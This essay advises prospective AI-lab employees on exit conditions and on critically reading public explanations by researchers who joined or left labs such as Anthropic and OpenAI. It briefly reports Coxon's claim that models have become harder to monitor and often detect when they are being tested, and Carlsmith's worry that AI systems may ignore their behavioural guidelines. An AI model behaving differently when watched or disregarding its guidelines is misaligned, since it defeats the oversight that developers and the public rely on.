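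Publishing can bring in objections that Marta and Joel didn't think of, but the evidence on how much new objections change people's views is rather discouraging. The debaters learned new opposing arguments, yet the gap between the two sides barely closed.

A more hopeful result from the same tournaments is that people's own politics affected their factual beliefs less after the debates, by 1.4 percentage points compared with about 4.6 before. Many debaters had argued against their own political leanings, so the debate didn't require them to keep defending those leanings. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that disagreement lasts when people have to go on arguing for their side.

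If that is right, Anton would do better not to spend the evening after publication answering every comment. He could thank people for their serious objections, save those objections, and read them with Marta a month later, when he no longer has an audience. She could choose the strongest objection and ask him to write the best version of it he can. Nobody has tested this with people who have just taken jobs.

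The last use, naming exit conditions, has the best support of the four, since the minimum targets and the fixed stopping rule both reduced escalation. But that evidence comes from experiments on investment decisions, and withdrawing imaginary money from a supermarket strategy is much easier than giving up a salary and a team.

### Public and private exit conditions

Anton already has three exit conditions in his memo, and Joel has agreed to ask about them every December. Anton could leave it at that or also publish the conditions in the post.

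Publishing the conditions would make it more embarrassing for Anton to ignore them. Joel might forget, lose touch with Anton, or be too polite to press the point, but many other people could hold Anton to a public promise. His colleagues would probably be the most useful, because they can see things that Joel can't. The lab would also know about the conditions. It may not worry much about one researcher's threat to leave, but it might take more notice if half the safety team had published the same condition.

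Publishing also gives Anton a reason to be vague, because he knows strangers will hold him to what he writes. "I will leave if the lab stops taking safety seriously" sounds brave but commits him to almost nothing. In private, he can write a specific condition for leaving, such as "more than half of any six-month period on work outside safety," without worrying about how it would look if he were still there at 55%.

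Publicity could also make him defend staying. If a condition came close to being met, critics might quote it at him before he had thought about it, putting him back in the position of Fox and Staw's insecure managers. He might then argue about what he had meant by "explaining why". With Joel, he could say he wasn't sure and ask for another week.

No experiment seems to have compared public with private exit conditions, so all of this is inferred from studies of other things. The nearest evidence is that researchers found people equally likely to escalate whether they made decisions in public or in private. The researchers suggest that people may already have absorbed how others would judge them. If so, keeping the conditions private won't spare Anton the urge to justify himself, and publishing them may do less harm than he fears.

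A more practical difficulty is that outsiders can't see most of what Anton has promised to act on, such as how he spends his time. They would notice if the lab released a model, but perhaps not that the safety team had objected in writing. If a manager told him to keep a finding from outside testers, almost nobody else would know. Publishing these conditions would make him look accountable while leaving him almost the only person able to report a breach.

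Even Joel won't know everything, because Anton may have to keep some of the lab's information confidential. They could agree that Anton will tell Joel when a condition has been met, without saying which one, and will then either give notice or explain as much as he is allowed to. This depends on Anton's honesty, but it is harder to lie to a friend in person once a year than to stay silent online.

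The two kinds of condition therefore suit different events. Anton can keep the three precise conditions with Joel, say in the post that they exist, and publish a fourth that anyone could check:

> I will give notice if, a month after releasing a major new model, the lab still hasn't published the safety tests it promised.

Before posting it, Anton should ask Joel, who knows little about AI, how he would find out whether this had happened. Joel will probably want to know what counts as "major" and where the lab made its promise. Anton should put both answers in the post, since he would otherwise be tempted to settle them in his own favour later.

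## Reading published explanations for joining an AI lab

Anton's post will join a small collection of public explanations by people who have moved to AI labs. Applicants read them for arguments, and perhaps also for the comfort of knowing that somebody thoughtful has faced the same choice. The research on accountability suggests asking five questions about each one:

- When did the author write it, relative to the decision?
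- Which readers did the author expect, and who saw the text before publication?
- Which objections does the author state as strongly as a critic would?
- What does the author leave out?
- What would make the author leave?

The questions apply equally to people who explain why they left a lab, though readers may be tempted to be strict only with those whose choice they dislike.

### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

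Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025) is probably the most thorough explanation so far. Carlsmith had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he came to lead a team that studied how soon very powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He was joining Anthropic to help write the document that describes how the company wants its model, Claude, to think and behave.

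He published the post after leaving his old job and shortly before starting the new one. He says that communications staff at both employers saw it first, but that he speaks only for himself. Outsiders can't know whether the staff asked for changes, or whether he softened a sentence because he knew they would read it. But a communications department would hardly have chosen much of what he published. He thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself could play an important part in that. He also believes that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safely, and that a wiser world wouldn't let any of them try.

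He also raises an objection to his own role that few outsiders would have thought of. Most of the danger may come from AI systems that ignore the document describing how they should behave, in which case improving the document would achieve little. He gives this some weight, but replies that a system could also do terrible things while following badly written instructions, and that the document affects other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

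For each objection in Anton's invented memo, Marta asked whether he would refuse the job if the problem it raised turned out to be worse than he thought. Carlsmith's objections look rather different under the same test.

He discusses at length whether Anthropic does more harm than good. He thinks it probably does more good, because a leading lab can do things that outsiders can't, such as publishing evidence of danger from its own models, and Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He is less sure than he would like. He adds that the answer needn't decide whether to join, since a person can do good work inside a harmful institution. So by his own account, he might still have joined if he had reached the opposite view.

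Carlsmith also considers the worry that Anthropic already employs a large share of the people concerned about AI safety, which may encourage groupthink and make them reluctant to criticise the company. He agrees that this is a real downside, but he mostly accepts it and doesn't treat it as a reason to refuse. Some people think the priority should be restraining AI development from outside the labs. He replies that the world also needs research on making AI safe, and that labs can themselves support restraint.

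His freedom to write does pass Marta's test. Before he joined, he and Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval to publish anything about his work there. He could write freely about everything else, as long as he made clear that he spoke for himself and kept the communications staff informally up to date. If he finds he can't write as much as he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

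The comparison with other jobs also passes, but he says he won't explain his thinking about it, even though much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere. In a footnote, he calls this the most likely reason he would leave. Readers therefore can't examine the consideration most able to change his decision. He may have good reasons for withholding it, since other employers might not want him to discuss them in public. But an applicant who borrows his argument will get a careful case that a decent person may work at Anthropic, and very little help deciding whether to work there or do something else.

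One commenter read the post as a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic, and accused Carlsmith of straining to excuse a decision he knew was wrong. Another replied that Carlsmith probably weighed the objections differently. The accusation does at least show that the post is far from ordinary bolstering, which would have produced a one-sided list of reasons for joining.

Carlsmith's post may be balanced because he weighed everything before he decided. He may also have known that many of his readers were severe critics of the labs who would notice any objection he left out. And he had published long reports on AI risk for years, so he could hardly have stopped mentioning it. A reader can't tell from the post alone which of these explanations are true.

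The earlier reports do help in one respect, because readers can compare them with the post and see whether his view of the danger softened when he had a job to justify. He says that a year of thinking through the best available plan made him more pessimistic, which isn't what one would expect from somebody talking himself into a job. (Pressure could still have affected the step from the danger to the decision, where there is no earlier statement to compare.)

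### The argument about equity

Carlsmith acknowledged in the post that owning shares in Anthropic could bias him. He said he would try to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable leaving or seeing the shares lose their value. In the comments, a critic named Adam asked why he was taking shares at all, arguing that someone whose work might show a model to be unsafe shouldn't stand to lose a huge sum by saying so.

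An Anthropic employee who owns shares replied that they rarely thought about the money when arguing inside the company for things that would lose it business. They thought colleagues and a secure, high-status job influenced them much more. Another reader pointed out that people don't notice everything that affects their choices, which fits the research on predecisional distortion. But the employee may be right that colleagues matter more than money, in which case a new recruit needs a plan for handling both influences.

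Carlsmith's reply to Adam was more candid than the post. He thanked Adam for prompting him to think more seriously about the issue, and agreed that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing the shares would remove much of it, though people can also fear losing a salary. But he wouldn't casually turn down that much money. He might give some away, and he also cared about security, freedom in choosing later jobs, helping his family and perhaps having children. He planned to accept the shares for now, keep thinking, talk to colleagues and friends, and give up the shares later if he decided he should.

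Readers learned more about Carlsmith's reasons because of Adam's question, but his plan didn't change. That doesn't prove bolstering, because a person with a good answer to an objection would also keep the same plan. His promise to reconsider is weaker. He said that a change in his role or influence might alter his view, but he didn't say which change, so nobody will be able to tell him when he should reconsider. He could have promised, for example, to give up the shares if he gained a say in whether to release a model.

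Carlsmith had written that he supported efforts to stop private companies from imposing this kind of risk on everyone. Another reader asked why, then, he hadn't signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it. He answered that he wasn't sure what sort of public support to require, and that he might still sign. The question was a good one because he had more to lose by answering it than by writing a paragraph about his worries.

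### Three shorter explanations from Anthropic recruits

Evan Hubinger left the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, for Anthropic in January 2023. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic two years later and explained why in *Career Update* (2025). Fabien Roger announced in a short note that he would leave Redwood Research, another non-profit working on AI safety, for one of Anthropic's safety teams.

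| Author | When the text appeared | Main reason for joining | Case against joining, as the author put it | What would prompt a rethink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | The week before starting | To be closer to the most capable models | Anthropic's work on stronger models increases competition between labs | Nothing specific |
| Carlini | After several months of choosing | To influence the design of models before release | Labs have "real downsides", and nobody should trust a company completely | The end of the first year, or signs that human-level AI is near |
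| Roger | A few months before starting | Perhaps better or more useful research | He doesn't endorse everything Anthropic does | A review the following February or March |

Hubinger's post is the oldest of the three, so readers can compare it with what came later. He now leads alignment science at Anthropic. In September 2026, after a colleague resigned in protest, he publicly agreed with the colleague's warning. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one.

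Hubinger's decision to stay may be consistent with his reasons for joining, although some readers will think that anybody who believes this should resign. He had already called himself pessimistic about the risk in 2023, and he joined because he thought bold bets made sense in a bad situation. He may have expected 2026 to look much like this. But he didn't say at the outset what would make him leave, so readers can't tell whether things are now worse than he was prepared to accept.

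Unlike Carlsmith, Carlini shares how he compared his options. He considered joining Anthropic, starting a security non-profit that several funders were interested in, and, more briefly, applying to universities. He thought he was better at doing technical work than at advising other people on theirs, which counted against the non-profit and universities. Joining Anthropic was also the easiest choice to reverse. If it went badly, he could leave after two months without hurting anyone else, whereas a non-profit would need him for two or three years.

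This is a good argument, but it considers only how much leaving would harm other people. New colleagues, habits and income can also make leaving harder for the person who joined. Carlini's promise of a single year helps, because he will have to decide whether to stay instead of staying by default.

He also researched the company more than most applicants do, spending well over 20 hours talking to people at every level, from the founders to junior researchers. They consistently told him that they cared about safety in the same way he did, but all of them worked there. He admits that Anthropic gave him assurances about his research that another applicant might not get.

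Carlini first wrote a longer document for his colleagues at Google DeepMind, explaining why he was leaving. For the public version, he cut the details of his complaints because he saw no strong public interest in them, and he added a part about choosing Anthropic. He deliberated for months, but he wrote the published account after he had decided.

Roger's note contains only a few sentences of reasons, but he did the most to let readers follow up. He promised to reconsider on a stated date and publish his views, and he linked to a prediction market on what he would do. One commenter suggested that he also write down in advance what he meant by better safety research, because otherwise his idea of good research might gradually come to resemble whatever Anthropic did. Roger listed some general considerations and said he had shared a long private document with people he trusted.

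When the date came, he was in the middle of projects that would have been hard to do elsewhere, so he put off the review for another two to four months. About a year after the move, he published an assessment in which he wrote that his output had been relatively low, mainly because he hadn't found projects with good enough core ideas. He thought he had overestimated how much easier a lab would make his experiments and underestimated how useful its data would be. He decided to stay but to work more closely with his former colleagues.

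An unkind reader could say that Roger found a new reason to stay when the old one failed. A kinder one could say that he learned something and reported it honestly. The commenter's suggestion would have helped here, because a public definition of better research would have given both readers something to check. (The private document may contain one.)

### Statements from 2026

Brendan Gregg, an engineer who specialises in making large computer systems run efficiently, published *Why I joined OpenAI* in February 2026, after starting the job. He had kept a log of 26 interviews and meetings with AI companies. His main doubt was whether ordinary people really used AI, and a hairstylist who used ChatGPT all the time helped to remove it. An estate agent, a tax accountant and a part-time beekeeper had told him similar things.

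Gregg treats the enormous cost of data centres as a reason to join, because he could make them more efficient. He lists pay as a consideration but doesn't return to it. He doesn't discuss whether AI could cause a catastrophe, or what would make him leave OpenAI.

He may still have thought about these things. Dozens of people at a conference for Linux engineers had asked him where he was going and why, and he wrote the post to answer them all at once. Their questions were probably about the engineering. He says nobody asked him to write the post, which may well be true, but he also uses it to tell readers that OpenAI is hiring.

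Other recruits say even less. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's best-known former researchers, joined Anthropic in May 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote on X that the next few years of work on language models would be "especially formative" and that he was eager to get back to research. The post had nearly three million views within an hour, but an applicant can learn little from it beyond the fact that he joined.

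Dean Ball, the main staff author of the Trump administration's AI plan, gave a longer explanation for joining OpenAI to lead a new policy team. He announced the move in *That Untravell'd World*, an issue of his newsletter Hyperdimensional, about three weeks before he started. When OpenAI approached him, he had been thinking for a few months about joining a lab, because he felt that his ideas about how labs should govern themselves would stay abstract as long as he was outside one.

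Ball would have refused the job if OpenAI had insisted on approving his writing. Readers can partly check this condition by watching whether he ever disagrees with the company in public. He admits to some exceptions, such as lawsuits and confidential plans, and says he will have to find a suitable tone for the new role. He doesn't expect to disagree sharply with OpenAI because he has talked to its leaders for years. In Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), a reporter asked why he had chosen that company, and he praised its past breakthroughs and talented staff. His answer gives reasons to admire OpenAI but doesn't explain how he thought it compared with other labs on safety.

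Ball's announcement also contained no exit conditions. He gave some only when Nathan Labenz asked for them in the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. OpenAI did not see the interview before its release. Before entering the White House, Ball had written himself a letter about what he believed and what would make him resign, because he worried that power might corrupt him. He hadn't yet written one for OpenAI, but he had thought that morning that he should, since the new job would probably matter more.

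Ball then named two warning signs. One was that OpenAI might give up too much control to the government in order to keep its business going. The other was that his team might exist only for show, producing thoughtful papers that changed nothing. Both are sensible, but only he could say when a compromise had gone too far. He was wary of being more specific in case he committed himself to the wrong thing.

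Ball said he would have resigned when the government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, since that was one of his red flags. He had already left by then and never had to act on it, so his earlier letter doesn't show whether such warnings work.

Ball said more about this subject in answer to one question from Labenz than in a long announcement. An applicant who knows somebody at a lab can ask the same question. Detailed explanations for joining Google DeepMind seem harder to find, so asking may be the only way to learn how people there decided.

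### The critics' case

Many critics of these explanations consider the writers sincere but too trusting of the company. Carlsmith's view that Anthropic does more good than harm rests largely on his hope that it will share evidence of danger, support good regulation and perhaps switch from building stronger models to safety research at the right time. Critics say Anthropic's record gives little reason to expect this.

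They allege that Anthropic's leaders let early investors and recruits believe the company wouldn't advance AI capabilities, and that it later released models that did. They say its safety policy once included a promise to plan for a pause in training, which the company removed without announcing the change. They also accuse it of working to weaken a California safety bill while appearing fairly sympathetic to the bill. They think applicants should treat Anthropic as an ordinary competitor in a dangerous race, and they urge its staff to write down in advance what evidence would make them leave.

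Carlsmith deals with several such complaints in a footnote. He agrees that there is at least some evidence that investors got that impression, and says that a broken commitment would be a reason to trust the company's other commitments less. He also thinks it was bad that Anthropic had secret agreements, since ended, that stopped former staff from criticising it. But he hasn't looked in detail into the changes to the safety policy, which is a weak point because his argument depends heavily on a lab's willingness to keep its safety promises.

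Carlsmith also warns against relying on Anthropic to do the right thing when this would badly damage its business. Yet the actions that matter most could be the ones that damage it most. He thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the AI race unilaterally, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. His post didn't name any conditions that would make this the right choice, so readers asked what they were.

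Some of the critics' evidence supports joining. They say that Anthropic became less hostile to the California bill because its staff objected, and that other leading labs behaved worse. If that is right, employees who care about safety have at least some influence. The critics would answer that the staff won a friendlier letter but the company never formally supported the bill. An applicant could ask people on both sides what the biggest sacrifice is that the lab has made because its staff insisted.

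The commenter who accused Carlsmith of tying himself in knots also made a point that is harder to answer. Carlsmith asks whether a person may work at a harmful organisation, but doesn't discuss working against it. The commenter thought Carlsmith might achieve a great deal as a lobbyist or public advocate for an international treaty on AI. Carlsmith may have thought about this and rejected it for good reasons, but those reasons would be in the comparison he chose not to publish.

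### Explanations for leaving

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He wrote a letter to his colleagues, posted it on Twitter before going in for his last day, and reprinted it a few days later in *Why I Left Anthropic*. He hadn't expected so many people to read the letter.

He writes that the world is in peril from several connected crises, including AI. He says he has repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, and that Anthropic constantly faces pressure to set aside what matters most. He gives no example, and he doesn't discuss the obvious objection to leaving, that the safeguards he helped build might suffer without him. He hoped his next steps would include writing, coaching and perhaps a poetry degree.

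Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* mocked the letter for being vague, which is partly fair. But Sharma explains in a footnote that he had described the pressures in more detail in two internal documents, which confidentiality agreements prevent him from sharing. Much like Carlsmith's readers, his readers have the conclusion but are missing an important part of the argument.

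Jacob Coxon, the colleague whose warning Hubinger endorsed, had a much larger audience. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on the first and largest stage of training models. In September 2026, he announced on X that he was leaving the industry because both companies were racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but as Stanciuc points out, he didn't claim it was fake. He also said that his colleagues stay because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

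In an interview with *Scoop* the next day (Mills, 2026), Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared that pressure to race would force it to cut corners. So part of his warning was a prediction. Someone who read only his posts, in which he said that neither company was acting responsibly, could easily have thought he had seen corners being cut.

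He had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have become his. That is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, and it makes nonsense of the suspicion that the warning was a marketing stunt. It doesn't make him right about the danger. In the same way, Carlsmith's decision to accept shares doesn't make him wrong. (Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, which he criticised just as strongly.)

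Coxon's explanation is least complete about those four months. He had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, so he already knew a lot about how labs behave. He told Mills that models had become harder to monitor and now often detect when they are being tested. This, combined with the pressure to win, was his breaking point, he said. A page from the week he joined, describing what he expected and what would make him leave, would let readers judge how much Anthropic or its models had surprised him.

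People who leave a lab still want to justify themselves. Someone who resigns in front of millions takes a position at least as publicly as someone who joins, and many new followers will hope to hear that it was the right one. But people who leave may find it easier to admit how the job affected them. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage, who had advised the company's leaders on preparing for very advanced AI, conceded that working there had probably biased him to some extent, and that it had affected how people received what he said. Carlsmith expected both problems before he joined Anthropic, so he has at least told his readers what to watch for.

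### How people decided, and who never says

Carlsmith, Hubinger, Carlini, Roger, Gregg and Ball all published their reasons after accepting a job, but they may have done their thinking beforehand. Carlini compared his options for months, and Ball was considering a move before he had an offer. But an author can also sincerely describe months of deliberation that consisted mostly of leaning towards one answer. Readers can't tell from a post's date whether its author weighed the options or mostly leaned towards one.

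A document written before the author accepted the job would be better evidence. If Roger wrote his long private document before he accepted, the people he shared it with know much more about his reasoning than anyone who read only the public note. An applicant who admires a published explanation could ask its author whether an earlier draft exists and what changed. Some authors will refuse, but Hubinger added a line to his post offering to talk to anyone with an offer from Anthropic, so the request isn't unreasonable.

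The people who publish also differ from most people who join. Carlsmith, Ball and Karpathy already had large readerships, and Gregg was well known in his field. Such people can often negotiate terms that others can't, as Carlini did. They also tend to write well, which makes their reasons sound stronger than they are. Thousands of other employees have explained their decision only privately, if at all, and nobody knows whether they made it more or less carefully.

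Published explanations for declining a job at an AI lab are even harder to find, probably because someone who stays in the same job has no news to announce, may want to apply again later, and could seem to be boasting about the offer.

Published explanations can badly mislead an applicant, even one who reads widely, if people who join publish their reasons more often than people who decline. Suppose 100 careful people receive offers and half of them decline. If ten of those who accept publish their reasons and only one of those who decline does, the applicant will find ten thoughtful cases for joining and one against. Reading all eleven carefully wouldn't reveal that the group was evenly divided.

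The applicant could instead ask friends in the field who has turned down a similar job, and talk to that person. The five questions would still be useful in that conversation, because someone who declined may have done so to stay near their parents and only come up with the ethical argument a month later.
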